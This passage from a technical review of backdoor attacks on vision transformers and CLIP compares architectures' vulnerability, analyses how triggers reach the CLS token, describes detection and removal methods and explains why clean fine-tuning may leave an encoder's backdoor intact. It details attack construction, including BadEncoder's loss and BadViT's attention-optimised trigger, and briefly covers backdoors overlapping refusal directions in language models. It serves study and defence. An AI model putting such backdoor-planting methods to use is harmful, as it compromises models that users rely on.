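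Editing the model reduced TrojanNN's ASR to zero, but the edited model no longer recognised any real images of the target class. The same failure affected the unusual bus in the toy example, but here it affected the whole class. An ASR of zero means little when a model never predicts the target class, because the trigger could still be pushing images into other wrong classes. Overall accuracy barely reflects the damage, since losing one class in a hundred lowers it by at most one percentage point.

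On CIFAR-10 the side effect must have been smaller on average, because average clean accuracy fell by only 1.5 points. Misclassifying every image of the target class would have lowered it by nearly ten.

Language models show a similar side effect. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) found that a single direction captures most of a backdoor but overlaps with the directions that make a model refuse harmful requests. Removing the backdoor direction alone made the model more harmful, so the paper's method keeps four refusal directions fixed while it removes the backdoor. A similar edit to a ViT could try to protect the target class, but some of the overlap may be unavoidable because the backdoor works by producing evidence for that class.

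### From the patch tokens to the CLS token

The directions at different layers show how far information about the trigger has moved from the patch tokens to the CLS token. For triggers with a fixed pattern, the all-token direction already works in the earliest layers, but the CLS direction has almost no effect there because the information is still in the patch tokens. This information takes a different form in each patch token. For example, a blended cartoon puts an ear in one patch and a whisker in another, so the network needs a different detector for each.

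The success of all-token steering at early layers is only weak evidence that the network has combined the trigger's parts into one feature. Blending a trigger pattern $p$ into an image $x$ with opacity $\alpha$ changes the image by $\alpha(p - x)$. Averaged over many images, this change is $\alpha(p - \bar x)$, where $\bar x$ is the average image. Because the patch embedding is linear, adding the average change in the embeddings to a clean image's tokens before the first attention layer is almost the same as blending in $p$. Success there shows that the pattern activates the backdoor, which the experimenters already knew.

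A warp changes pixels mainly along the edges of objects. Those edges lie in different places in different images, so much of the change cancels out when averaged across images. This fits what Karayalçin and colleagues found for WaNet, BPP and InputAware, where steering all tokens in the early layers had a lower attack success rate than the real trigger.

In most models, the share of clean images that the CLS direction sends to the target class jumps within two or three layers, and which layers these are depends on the attack. For SSBA, the jump came at layer 5 on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet and at layer 6 on CIFAR-10. For a given attack, the curves had similar shapes across datasets and at 5% and 10% poisoning.

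The triggers of WaNet, SSBA and BPP, which people can hardly see, reached the CLS token earlier than the fixed patterns did. Karayalçin and colleagues suggest that these attacks leave small traces all over the image, which the network can detect in each token separately. A fixed pattern requires detectors that depend on position, and combining their results takes more layers.

Subtraction often keeps improving after the CLS jump. This may be because the other tokens still hold some of the trigger, or because subtracting a late-layer direction stops the model from ever predicting the target class. The recall figures for weight removal make the second explanation plausible for at least some attacks.

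Karayalçin and colleagues repeated the steering tests on Tiny-ImageNet with two other transformers, DeiT-S and Swin-S. DeiT is a ViT trained with a method that needs less data. Swin has no CLS token, so they used the average of all its tokens instead. With BadNets, all-token steering worked from the first layers and CLS steering worked only in the last few. With WaNet, all-token steering began to work a few layers in and CLS steering around the middle of the network. The broad pattern held in both designs, though for only two attacks.

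### Adversarial examples along the same direction

In another experiment, Karayalçin and colleagues tested whether a network uses the backdoor direction on images without the trigger. They used projected gradient descent (PGD), which searches for a tiny change to the pixels that changes a classifier's answer. They limited the change to 8 of the 255 brightness levels per pixel and did not specify a target class.

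On CIFAR-100 at a 10% poisoning rate, the BPP model assigned 41% of the altered images to the target class, compared with 4% for WaNet and 0.2% for the blended attack. Karayalçin and colleagues measured the cosine of the angle between the change in the CLS token and the backdoor direction (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle). In layer 6, the cosine for images that moved to the target class averaged 0.80 with BPP and 0.68 with WaNet, compared with 0.23 and −0.13 for images that moved elsewhere. BadNets showed no such difference in that layer.

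In the BPP and WaNet models, then, the search had often found small pixel changes that activated the backdoor without the original trigger. A visible patch is much harder to imitate with such small changes.

When PGD started from triggered images, it mostly shifted their representations against the backdoor direction. Afterward, the model assigned 22% to 29% of images with a blended or warping trigger to their original class, depending on the poisoning rate, though the search didn't aim for that class. In the late layers, the change in the CLS token pointed strongly away from the backdoor direction, often even when the new prediction was wrong. Late layers are less informative here, though, because any change that moves an image out of the target class is likely to reduce the evidence for that class.

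### Traces in the weights

If a trigger reaches the CLS token early, the early layers may already write evidence for the target class into the residual stream. Karayalçin and colleagues turned this idea into a test for backdoored models that requires neither images nor the trigger. Let $c_i$ be the head's weight vector for class $i$, and $W_l$ an output matrix in layer $l$. Each class gets the score

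$$s_i = \sum_{l}\sum_j \mathbb{1}\!\left[\,\left|c_i^{\top}W_l\right|_j > t\,\right],$$

which counts how many entries in the first few layers align with that class by more than a threshold $t$. An ordinary class should need many layers of processing, so its score should be low. To see whether the highest score stands out, they computed

$$Z = \frac{s_{\text{top}} - s_{\text{second}}}{\max(\sigma,\,t)},$$

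where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of all scores except the highest. A value above 3 marks the model as backdoored and names the suspected target class.

The scheme detected WaNet and BPP easily, and for WaNet it identified the right class under many combinations of threshold and number of layers. SSBA was often borderline. TrojanNN and other patch attacks left no clear sign, which is consistent with their reaching the CLS token later. The test takes about a minute per model, but the user must choose the threshold and the number of layers without knowing the attack. Karayalçin and colleagues also expect that an attacker who controls training could evade it fairly easily.

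This test is the only part of their method that works without the trigger. The other parts need pairs of clean and triggered images, which a user who suspects a model is backdoored doesn't have. The user would first have to reconstruct the trigger, and an inaccurate reconstruction could give a different direction.

### Attention heads and MLPs in CLIP

CLIP's vision transformers allow a finer breakdown. Since each layer adds its output to the residual stream, the final CLS vector is a sum of contributions:

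$$z = z_0 + \sum_{l,h,i} a_{l,h,i} + \sum_l m_l .$$

Here $z_0$ is the starting vector, $a_{l,h,i}$ is what attention head $h$ in layer $l$ copies from token $i$, and $m_l$ is the output of layer $l$'s MLP. The formula leaves out the normalisation and linear map that CLIP applies at the end. Comparing these terms with and without the trigger shows which components carry its effect into the output.

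*A Closer Look at Backdoor Attacks on CLIP* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that patch triggers mainly affect attention heads, most of them in the last layer, while triggers that cover the whole image mainly affect MLPs across several late layers. This makes sense because a patch is in one place, and only attention can carry its information to the CLS token. A trigger that covers the whole image is present in every token, so an MLP can process it without information from other tokens.

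The affected heads are in late layers, which agrees with BadNets appearing late in DeiT and Swin. However, the decomposition measures only what each component adds directly to the final vector, so an early layer that detects the trigger and passes the result to a later one would hardly show up. The CLIP results therefore don't contradict the finding by Karayalçin and colleagues that WaNet appears earlier in the models they studied.

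Some heads in CLIP's last layer keep their normal roles, such as representing colour or location. In one example, Hu and colleagues fine-tuned a CLIP ViT-L/14 on CIFAR-10 with BadNets poisoning. They used TextSpan, an algorithm that describes a head's output in words, to list the top five concepts for each of four late heads. Adding the trigger left 17 of the 20 concepts unchanged in a model fine-tuned on clean data, but only six in the backdoored model. Those six included all five concepts for one head in the last layer.

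Four heads are a small sample, and the words are hard to interpret. They include "bathrooms" and "bedclothes", although CIFAR-10 contains only animals and vehicles. The comparison also doesn't test whether the changed heads cause the misclassification.

Better causal evidence about heads comes from related problems. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues studied images with misleading words written on them, which can fool CLIP without any backdoor. They located specialised heads in the second half of the network that carry the written text to the CLS token, so clean CLIP models already have a route by which a small local pattern can change the classification. Poisoned training could use this route, although nobody seems to have tested whether it does. In language models, *Backdoor Attribution* (2025) found that disabling about 3% of the attention heads reduced the ASR by about 90%.

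A trigger may suppress an image's content as well as shift its representation. In feature plots in *Defending Multimodal Backdoored Models by Repulsive Visual Prompt Tuning* (2024), triggered images in a backdoored CLIP model cluster around the trigger, regardless of the images' content. A constant shift would preserve the differences between the images. If the trigger also suppresses content, subtracting one direction can't bring it back, which may be another reason steering restored only about half of the triggered images in the ViT-B/16 models. However, such plots can exaggerate clusters, so they don't show how much content is lost.

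Attention often shifts towards the trigger. *DetectViT* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this shift as a detection signal, since a patch trigger draws nearly all attention heads to one spot, while a blended trigger affects them unevenly.

All of these studies examine models after training, so they can show which components carry a backdoor but not how it formed. Wang and Arora address that question theoretically in *Backdoor Attacks in Token Selection of Attention Mechanism*, analysing how poisoned data can exploit the way attention selects tokens. For a pretrained ViT, computing the backdoor direction at regular intervals during fine-tuning would show whether training creates a new direction for the trigger or strengthens one the clean encoder already had.

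## Whether transformers are more vulnerable than convolutional networks

In a ViT, a patch trigger reaches the CLS token through attention, which can give one small region far more weight than the rest of the image. This is a reason to expect transformers to be easier to backdoor than CNNs. Experiments with patch triggers mostly support this, but the gap is large only when the encoder is frozen. With full fine-tuning it shrinks to a few points, and in one test with a very faint overlay the transformers were much harder to backdoor than the CNNs.

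The main studies directly comparing transformers with convolutional networks date from 2023 and 2024. Papers from 2025 and 2026 add evidence on moved triggers, hybrid designs and patch size, usually as side results. Nobody seems to have published a clean comparison, which would need two encoders that differ only in their use of attention, with the same pretraining data, training recipe, size, accuracy and input resolution.

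### Frozen encoders

Subramanya, Koohpayegani and colleagues compared seven ImageNet encoders in *A Closer Look at Robustness of Vision Transformers to Backdoor Attacks* (2024). For each of ten pairs of source and target classes, they added 600 poisoned images to the training set, froze the encoder and trained the final linear layer for ten epochs. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on source-class images.

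| Encoder | Accuracy without poisoning | BadNets | Hidden trigger | WaNet | Average ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 (CNN) | 71.6% | 63.0% | 55.0% | 12.8% | 43.6% |
| ResNet-18 (CNN) | 66.7% | 56.2% | 41.8% | 26.0% | 41.3% |
| ResNet-50 (CNN) | 73.9% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 32.2% | 39.8% |
| PatchConv (CNN with attention at the end) | 82.1% | 46.2% | 38.4% | 35.4% | 40.0% |
| ViT-Base | 79.1% | 69.6% | 61.4% | 41.8% | 57.6% |
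| CaiT (deeper ViT) | 82.3% | 68.7% | 81.6% | 29.3% | 59.9% |
| ResMLP (no attention or convolution) | 74.8% | 27.0% | 23.2% | 27.8% | 26.0% |

The attacks' average success rate was 14 to 18 percentage points higher on ViT-Base than on the three ordinary CNNs. The paper calls ViT the least robust design, although the average success rate was slightly higher on CaiT. The ranking also depends on the attack, since WaNet worked less well on CaiT than on ResNet-50. ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so each attack's success rate was measured on 500 test images, and differences of a few points mean little.

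Because the encoders were frozen, these figures don't measure how easily each architecture learns to detect a new trigger. Subramanya and colleagues suggest that self-attention preserves low-level details deep into the network. If so, the trigger would cause a larger feature shift $d$, as defined earlier for linear heads, but they did not measure this shift.

Feature size doesn't explain the gap. A longer feature vector gives a linear head more directions in which to separate triggered images, but VGG16 and ResNet-50 pass longer vectors to their last layers (4,096 and 2,048 numbers) than ViT-Base does (768). Accuracy doesn't explain it either. PatchConv is almost exactly as accurate as CaiT, yet its average ASR is 20 points lower and matches that of the ResNets. PatchConv is a CNN with one attention block added at the end, so this result also shows that adding such a block isn't enough to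 produce the gap.

Differences in pretraining are harder to rule out. Subramanya and colleagues acknowledge that the encoders may have had different training and augmentation strategies. The SimCLR experiment showed that augmentation can matter a great deal.

### Replacing attention with fixed weights

Subramanya and colleagues also ran the closest thing to a controlled test of attention. They trained two versions of ViT-Small from scratch on ImageNet, the standard model and one with ResMLP's layers in place of self-attention. They left the CLS token, position embeddings and normalisation unchanged.

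Both kinds of layer mix information between tokens, but they set the weights differently:

$$\text{attention: } \sum_j A_{ij}(x)\,v_j \qquad\qquad \text{fixed mixing: } \sum_j M_{ij}\,z_j .$$

The attention weights $A_{ij}(x)$ depend on the image $x$, while the mixing weights $M_{ij}$ are learned during training and are then the same for every image.

Suppose the CLS token gives all 197 tokens equal weight, about 0.5% each. If a trigger raises one token's score by 5 before the softmax, that token's weight becomes

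$$\frac{e^5}{e^5+196} \approx 43\% .$$

With fixed mixing, the weight stays at 0.5% whatever the patch contains, so the trigger can change only the vector that this weight multiplies. Subramanya and colleagues give essentially this explanation for their result.

| Attack | ViT-Small with attention | ViT-Small with fixed mixing |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 69.0% | 54.4% |
| Hidden trigger | 56.2% | 37.4% |
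| WaNet | 27.4% | 20.4% |
| Average ASR | 50.9% | 37.4% |
| Accuracy without poisoning | 78.2% | 72.7% |

Replacing attention lowered the average ASR by 13.5 points, to slightly below the level of the three ordinary CNNs. The effect was about twice as large for the two patch attacks as for WaNet. This fits the explanation, because WaNet warps the whole image and doesn't depend on one token dominating.

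The change also lowered accuracy by 5.5 points, and a weaker encoder might respond less to triggers for reasons unrelated to attention. However, ResNet-18 was the least accurate encoder in the main comparison and still had an average ASR of 41.3%, so low accuracy doesn't guarantee a low ASR. The ablation is good evidence that attention contributes to the gap, but it covers only one small model with a frozen encoder.

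### Full fine-tuning and the patch grid

Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (*You Are Catching My Attention*, 2023) fine-tuned pretrained ResNets and DeiTs on ImageNet with 10% of the images poisoned, for one epoch at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$. The patch triggers were white squares, and the blended trigger was a Hello Kitty picture at 2% or 4% opacity in training and 20% at test time.

| Trigger | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | DeiT-T | DeiT-S |
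|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-pixel square, aligned with the patch grid | 91.5% | 94.1% | 96.3% | 96.3% |
| 16-pixel square, moved 8 pixels right and down | 92.4% | 94.6% | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| 24-pixel square, starting at the image corner | 92.7% | 95.5% | 97.1% | 96.6% |
| 32-pixel square, starting at the image corner | 93.5% | 95.7% | 97.5% | 98.8% |
| Blended, 2% opacity in training | 94.8% | 94.7% | 21.2% | 21.6% |
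| Blended, 4% opacity in training | 99.2% | 99.9% | 91.5% | 94.8% |

The aligned 16-pixel square replaces one whole DeiT patch, so that patch's token contains only the trigger. After the move, the square covers a quarter of each of four patches, and each of their tokens mixes trigger with background. The move lowered the ASR by 5.2 points on DeiT-T and 2.3 points on DeiT-S. It slightly raised the ASR on both ResNets, so the new position wasn't simply worse for triggers in general.

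The 24-pixel square doesn't fit the grid either, but it covers one patch completely and three others partly, and it worked slightly better than the aligned 16-pixel square. The attacker may therefore need to cover only one patch fully. In attention maps, Yuan and colleagues saw a clear increase in attention to the trigger when it covered a whole patch, but no effective shift when it straddled several.

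With alignment, the DeiTs were 2 to 5 points more vulnerable than the ResNets. Without it, the two were about equally vulnerable, so a user who fine-tunes the whole encoder gains little protection by choosing one design over the other.

With the faintest overlay, at 2% opacity, the ResNets had a high ASR but also lost clean accuracy. ResNet-18's clean accuracy fell from 69.1% to 58.7% and ResNet-50's from 76.1% to 69.2%, while both DeiTs lost less than one point. The overlay changes a pixel by at most about five of 255 brightness levels, and the ResNets had apparently begun to respond to some clean images as if they contained it. The result is therefore weaker evidence that transformers resist blended triggers than it would seem from ASR alone.

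Doubling the opacity to 4% raised the ASR on both DeiTs above 90%. The models therefore differ in how visible the overlay must be for them to learn it in one epoch. Longer training might have closed the gap at 2%. DeiT's usual pretraining blends pairs of images as augmentation, which may make the model less sensitive to faint overlays. In the CLIP experiments described earlier, blended triggers were among the most successful.

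The single epoch also makes the attack depend heavily on the poisoning rate. On DeiT-T, the white square reached 94.2% at a 2% rate but only 0.02% at a 1% rate, or about 12,800 images. Subramanya and colleagues needed far fewer images against a frozen encoder, but they trained for ten epochs at a learning rate 100 times as high. A threshold found under one training schedule is therefore a poor guide to the threshold under another.

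Yuan and colleagues then designed BadViT, an attack with a trigger made specifically for transformers. They start with noise in a single patch and repeatedly adjust its pixels to increase the average attention that the other patches give it in every layer. They then use this patch as a fixed trigger in ordinary dirty-label poisoning. On DeiT-T, the attack reached an ASR of 100% at a 1% poisoning rate and 95.3% at 0.2%.

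BadViT shows that an attacker who knows the model can exploit attention. It doesn't show that transformers are more vulnerable than CNNs, because the comparison with ResNets used only plain triggers. A trigger optimised against a ResNet might improve just as much. BadViT also reached 100% attack success on LeViT, a hybrid of convolution and attention, so adding convolutional layers to a transformer didn't block the attack.

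### Similar pretraining on both sides

In *Defending Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformer via Patch Processing* (2023), Doan, Lao and colleagues compared transformers and CNNs with more similar pretraining. They fine-tuned models pretrained on ImageNet-21k, which is larger than the usual ImageNet, and poisoned less than 10% of each fine-tuning dataset. The best counterpart to ViT in their study is Big Transfer (BiT), a ResNet built for large-scale pretraining. The table gives the ASR of a BadNets patch, with clean accuracy in brackets.

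| Dataset | ViT | DeiT | BiT | VGG11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98.5% (98.9%) | 97.8% (98.8%) | 97.1% (98.5%) | 97.0% (93.4%) |
| GTSRB, German traffic signs | 96.5% (98.7%) | 95.6% (98.6%) | 94.8% (98.7%) | 91.2% (98.1%) |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 98.0% (86.5%) | 95.8% (87.8%) | 96.9% (81.0%) | 88.6% (61.9%) |

ViT was only 1.1 to 1.7 points more vulnerable than BiT, and BiT was more vulnerable than DeiT on Tiny-ImageNet. ViT and BiT were almost equally accurate on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. The larger gaps all involve VGG11, an older and usually less accurate CNN. Using VGG11 as the only CNN would have greatly exaggerated the difference between transformers and CNNs.

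With WaNet, every model had an ASR above 98%. Doan and colleagues conclude that ViTs are at least as vulnerable as CNNs, and perhaps slightly more so to patches. Their experiment can't show much more than that, because ASRs this high leave almost no room for a difference. Two architectures could both reach nearly 100% even if one needed far fewer poisoned images.

### A comparison that points the other way

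Transformers seem safer than convolutional networks in Zhu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, which tested the same ten attacks on a ResNet-18 and on a CLIP ViT-B/32 with a trained head. For five of the attacks, the attack success rates on the two models differed by at most 2.4 points. The table shows the other five.

| Attack | ResNet-18 | CLIP ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.7% | 97.0% |
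| ISSBA | 99.1% | 81.7% |
| Narcissus | 99.8% | 61.4% |
| Adap-Blend | 84.9% | 64.9% |
| Adap-Patch | 88.0% | 55.7% |

The ResNet trained for 200 epochs and the ViT for ten. The ResNet also apparently started from random weights, with an initial learning rate of 0.1.

Pretraining matters most for clean-label attacks such as Narcissus. Unlike a pretrained CLIP encoder, a network trained from scratch has to learn the image content and the trigger at the same time, and the trigger may be easier to learn.

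The images may also differ, because CLIP's ViT-B/32 normally takes 224-pixel input and a 32-pixel CIFAR-10 picture has to be enlarged sevenfold to fit. This smooths sharp pixel patterns, which could weaken an invisible trigger such as ISSBA's.

Any of these differences could explain part of the gap, and the experiment can't separate their effects from the effect of attention. A CLIP ResNet-50 fine-tuned for the same ten epochs would have been a much fairer comparison.

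### Moved triggers and hierarchical models

Transformers and convolutional networks may also differ in how precisely a trigger must keep its training position. In *PASTA*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) trained models with a trigger in one place and tested it everywhere else. For a pretrained ViT on ImageNet, the average ASR over all 196 positions was 99.3% with a trigger that replaced the central patch and 79.8% with one that added a faint pattern to it. A small CNN on CIFAR-10 averaged about 10% over 900 positions, because the backdoor stopped working once the trigger moved by a few pixels.

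This comparison is uneven. Liu and colleagues used different datasets and model sizes, and they moved the ViT's trigger in steps of 16 pixels, so it always filled exactly one patch, but moved the CNN's trigger one pixel at a time. A ViT applies the same linear map to every patch, so an aligned trigger produces the same content vector everywhere, and only the position embedding changes. That, rather than attention, could explain part of the effect. However, Liu and colleagues report that more advanced CNNs on a large dataset also tolerated very little movement.

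In the same paper, backdoored ViTs did not always tolerate a moved trigger. A 16 × 16 BadNets patch on ViT-Base had an ASR of 99.9% on ImageNet at its training position, but only 1.2% on average across all positions. Placement may explain the drop, since BadNets patches usually sit in a corner, and a faint pattern trained in the top-left corner worked well only along its own row and column of image patches.

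*Poisoning the Pixels* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) studied backdoors in semantic segmentation, where a model assigns a class to every pixel. Swin-T, a hierarchical transformer that applies attention within small windows and builds features at several scales, was about as vulnerable as the CNN ConvNeXt-T. The non-hierarchical transformers ViT-B and DeiT-S learned the backdoor less reliably.

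Zhang and colleagues suggest that cutting an image into patches and mixing them globally can weaken the signal of a small local trigger. This is nearly the opposite of the usual explanation for why ViTs are vulnerable. They offer it as an interpretation of the scores and don't test it separately. A segmentation backdoor also has to relabel particular regions, so a trigger that easily changes the label of a whole image may work less well for segmentation. Still, the result suggests that local, multi-scale processing may affect vulnerability as much as the choice between attention and convolution.

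### Size, patch width and where the trigger came from

Vulnerability varies enough among transformers to distort a comparison with CNNs. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* found that BadNets failed on ViT-T/16 and ViT-S/16 at a 1% poisoning rate, so the experiment used 10%. These two models have feature vectors of 192 and 384 dimensions, compared with 768 in ViT-B/16. The number of attention heads also doubles at each step, from 3 to 6 to 12, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of feature size. Whatever the cause, comparing a tiny ViT with a large ResNet at a low poisoning rate could make transformers look safe.

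Patch width may also affect vulnerability. In *Backdoor Vectors*, Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) found CLIP's ViT-L/14 more robust than its ViT-B/32 when they merged a backdoored model with clean ones. They suspect this is because their 22-pixel trigger fits inside a 32-pixel patch but not a 14-pixel one.

Abdelraheem and colleagues' CLIP experiments cast doubt on this as a general rule. Their 16-pixel trigger always touches at least four image patches in ViT-L/14, yet its ASR was above 99.7% on that model, compared with 84.5% on ViT-B/32. The two results need not conflict, because Pawlak and colleagues measured how well backdoors survive merging, which also depends on how far fine-tuning moved the weights.

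The network used to optimise a trigger can also make the attack more effective on one architecture than another. *IU* (2026) generated its trigger with a pretrained CNN and found a lower ASR on a ViT than on CNNs at the same poisoning rates, though the ViT's ASR still reached 75.4% at a rate of 0.62%. The paper attributes the lower ASR to the trigger transferring only partially between architectures. Narcissus also optimises its noise on a network, so the same problem could have contributed to its low score on CLIP if that network was a CNN.

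### How much to attribute to attention

The evidence that attention increases vulnerability is strongest for patch triggers on frozen encoders. In the ablation, attention contributed about 13 points on average, and the contrast between CaiT and PatchConv makes accuracy an unlikely explanation. Differences in pretraining recipes could still account for some of the gap between ViT-Base and the ResNets.

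When the whole encoder trains on plenty of poisoned images, patch triggers work more than 90% of the time on both transformers and convolutional networks in most tests. The success rate is a few points higher on transformers, and part of that gap depends on whether the trigger fills a patch. That part comes from how a ViT divides the image as well as from attention. Pretraining appears to matter at least as much as architecture, because the difference between ViT and BiT was small.

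Neither architecture is consistently more vulnerable to triggers that cover the whole image. With frozen encoders, WaNet favoured ViT-Base over the CNNs, but CaiT fell within the CNNs' range, and full fine-tuning made the attack almost perfect on every model. DeiT's resistance to a 2% overlay could come from attention, augmentation or the very short training run. For clean-label attacks under full fine-tuning, the large gap between ResNet-18 and CLIP can't be attributed to architecture.

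A better test would pretrain a ViT and a modern CNN such as ConvNeXt on the same data with the same augmentation, then fine-tune them on increasing numbers of poisoned images. Comparing how many poisoned images each model needs to reach an ASR of 50% would avoid the ceiling effect that hides differences in most existing results.

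## What clean fine-tuning does to a backdoor already in the encoder

Whether an inherited backdoor still works after the user trains on clean images depends first on whether the encoder's weights change at all.

### A frozen encoder under a new head

*BadEncoder* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021) showed how a backdoor in a frozen encoder passes to any suitable head. The attacker downloads a clean public encoder, alters it and publishes the altered copy. The attacker needs some unlabelled images and at least one photo of the target class, called the reference image, but no access to the user's data.

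Let $z$ be the clean encoder, $z'$ the altered one, $r$ the reference image and $T(x)$ an unlabelled image $x$ with the trigger added. The attacker trains $z'$ to minimise

$$L = -\underset{x}{\mathrm{avg}}\,\cos\big(z'(T(x)),\,z'(r)\big) \;-\; \lambda_1 \cos\big(z'(r),\,z(r)\big) \;-\; \lambda_2\,\underset{x}{\mathrm{avg}}\,\cos\big(z'(x),\,z(x)\big).$$

The first term gives every triggered image features like those of the reference image. The second keeps the reference image's own features unchanged, so a head trained later will probably classify it correctly. The third does the same for ordinary images, which preserves clean accuracy.

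Suppose the reference image shows a bus. A user trains a head on clean pictures of vehicles, and the head learns which region of feature space corresponds to buses. The altered encoder puts a car with a yellow square in that same region, so any head that recognises buses will also classify this car as a bus, even though none of the user's images contained a square. *TrojanZoo* (2020) offers a related explanation: such attacks hardly depend on the user's classifier because most heads are so simple that they act almost linearly, so a shift in the features directly shifts the scores.

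Jia and colleagues attacked CLIP with a 50 × 50 white square that covered about 5% of the image, and trained new heads on three clean datasets.

| Task | Target class | CA, clean encoder | CA, backdoored encoder | ASR, clean encoder | ASR, backdoored encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | priority sign | 82.36% | 82.14% | 5.37% | 99.33% |
| STL10 (animals and vehicles) | truck | 97.09% | 96.69% | 10.00% | 99.81% |
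| SVHN (house numbers) | digit one | 70.60% | 70.27% | 20.79% | 99.99% |

The reported ASR counts test images that already belong to the target class, which is why the clean encoder scores 10% on STL10. Including them makes little difference when the ASR is 99%. The trained heads had two hidden layers, so they were not strictly linear probes. With text prompts instead of a trained head, the ASR was above 99.8% on all three datasets.

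The paper doesn't specify which CLIP image encoder was attacked. In *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders*, Feng, Tao and colleagues (2023) used the official BadEncoder code on CLIP's ResNet-50, so the CLIP results above probably come from a CNN too.

The attack fails if the head misclassifies the reference image. In a test on a smaller encoder, Jia and colleagues tried three photos of trucks. One gave an ASR of 99.73%. The head misclassified the other two, which gave 11.64% and 0.23%. Using all three together gave 99.24%, so an attacker can avoid the problem by collecting a few more photos.

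### Tasks without the target class, and backdoors that a new head ignores

If the user's task has no class for buses, the attacker can't get the label "bus", but the trigger still changes the encoder's features. Feng and colleagues found that the features of 1,024 random images in a backdoored encoder had an average cosine similarity of 0.24 without the trigger and 0.99 with it. Because the triggered images have nearly identical features, a head trained on another task will tend to put most of them in a single class, which the attacker didn't choose.

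Liang and colleagues saw something similar when they trained linear heads on CLIP encoders with a "banana" backdoor. On SVHN, which contains only digits, the head classified 76.85% of images with their BadCLIP++ trigger as the same digit. They don't give the same figure for a clean encoder, and the head already misread about 40% of untriggered digits, so the backdoor may not explain all of that concentration. On CIFAR-100, which has no banana class either, the head assigned 86.63% of triggered images to a related category.

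A targeted attack needs the new task to include the target class, but that may not be enough. *CorruptEncoder* (2022), which poisons an encoder's pretraining data, reports ASRs of about 90% on three tasks that contained the target class, and concludes that any such task inherits the backdoor. Experiments by Liang and colleagues contradict this as a general rule. ImageNet includes their target class, banana, yet most of their CLIP backdoors almost vanished under a linear head trained on clean ImageNet images, even though the encoder's weights had not changed.

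| Attack on CLIP ResNet-50 | ASR with text prompts | ASR with a new linear head |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 97.00% | 0.19% |
| Blended | 99.62% | 0.01% |
| WaNet | 98.37% | 0.00% |
| BadEncoder | 88.97% | 1.38% |
| BadCLIP | 98.81% | 76.00% |
| BadCLIP++ | 99.99% | 87.43% |

A likely reason is that the poisoned captions taught the encoder to match triggered images to the *text* "banana". Triggered images can match that text without having the same features as photos of bananas, and a linear head learns only from photos. BadCLIP and BadCLIP++, the two backdoors that survived, also pull triggered images towards real target photos. The difference was even clearer on CLIP's ViT-B/32, where these two attacks reached 89.26% and 98.74% and no other attack exceeded 0.1%.

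This explanation doesn't cover every result. The original BadEncoder targets an image, and Jia and colleagues reached attack success rates above 99% with it, though on tasks with at most 43 classes instead of 1,000. Bansal and colleagues' backdoor also worked through a linear head, but they poisoned CLIP's pretraining from the start, whereas Liang and colleagues planted theirs by fine-tuning a pretrained CLIP model. So a frozen encoder keeps its backdoor, but a new head may not respond to it.

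### How a clean update changes the output on a triggered image

Now let the encoder train as well. Write $\theta$ for all the weights, and let $M(\theta)$ be the target class's score minus the true class's score on some triggered image. The backdoor beats the true class as long as $M$ is positive. If a training step changes the weights by $\Delta\theta$, then to first order

$$M(\theta + \Delta\theta) - M(\theta) \approx \nabla M \cdot \Delta\theta .$$

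With plain gradient descent, $\Delta\theta = -\eta g$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g$ is the gradient of the loss on clean images. The change becomes

$$\Delta M \approx -\eta\,\nabla M\cdot g = -\eta\,\lVert\nabla M\rVert\,\lVert g\rVert\cos\varphi ,$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle between the two gradients. Clean training weakens the backdoor only to the extent that the clean gradient points along $\nabla M$. If the two are at right angles, a small step leaves the triggered output where it was.

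As an extreme case, suppose one unit responds only to the trigger, a yellow square, and outputs zero for every clean image. The gradient for a weight leading out of that unit is the unit's output multiplied by an error signal, so it is zero on clean images. If the unit is a ReLU, a common type that outputs zero below a threshold, the weights leading into it also have zero gradient. Training on clean images then doesn't change this part of the backdoor, however many images the user has. Real networks are less clear-cut, because a unit that detects the trigger will also respond a little to other things.

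Suppose, for example, that $M = 6$, $\lVert\nabla M\rVert = 20$, $\lVert g\rVert = 1$ and $\eta = 0.01$, and that the gradients stay constant.

| $\cos\varphi$ | Change in $M$ per step | Steps until $M$ reaches zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.06 | 100 |
| 0.01 | −0.002 | 3,000 |
| 0 | 0 | never |
| −0.1 | +0.02 | never, and the backdoor gets stronger |

In practice $g$ shrinks as the model fits the clean data, so the later steps do even less.

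The approximation also leaves out curvature, which adds a term of size $\tfrac12\kappa\eta^2\lVert g\rVert^2$, where $\kappa$ measures how sharply $M$ bends along the step. Suppose $\kappa = 40$ and the curvature lowers $M$. With $\cos\varphi = 0.01$ and $\eta = 0.01$, this term doubles the drop in $M$ to 0.004 per step, and the backdoor lasts 1,500 steps. Raising $\eta$ to 0.1 multiplies the first-order term by 10 and the curvature term by 100, so $M$ drops by 0.22 per step and the backdoor is gone after about 27 steps. Orthogonal gradients therefore protect a backdoor much better when fine-tuning uses small steps than when it uses large ones.

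AdamW complicates this further because it rescales the step for each weight, so $\Delta\theta$ no longer points along $-g$. A weight with a tiny but steady clean gradient can move almost as far as any other, and $\nabla M\cdot\Delta\theta$ can be large even when $\nabla M\cdot g$ is close to zero. Weights with exactly zero gradient change only through weight decay, which shrinks them by only about 0.3% in 3,000 steps at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ and a decay of 0.1.

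### How close to orthogonal the gradients are

*Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks* is the main study of this question. According to Zhu and colleagues, it treats a backdoor as a second task that the network learns alongside the clean task, and examines the mainstream attacks and defences in terms of two properties, orthogonality and linearity. Peinemann and colleagues describe orthogonality as a right angle between the gradients of the two tasks. Linearity means that an almost perfectly poisoned network implements its backdoor as an affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant).

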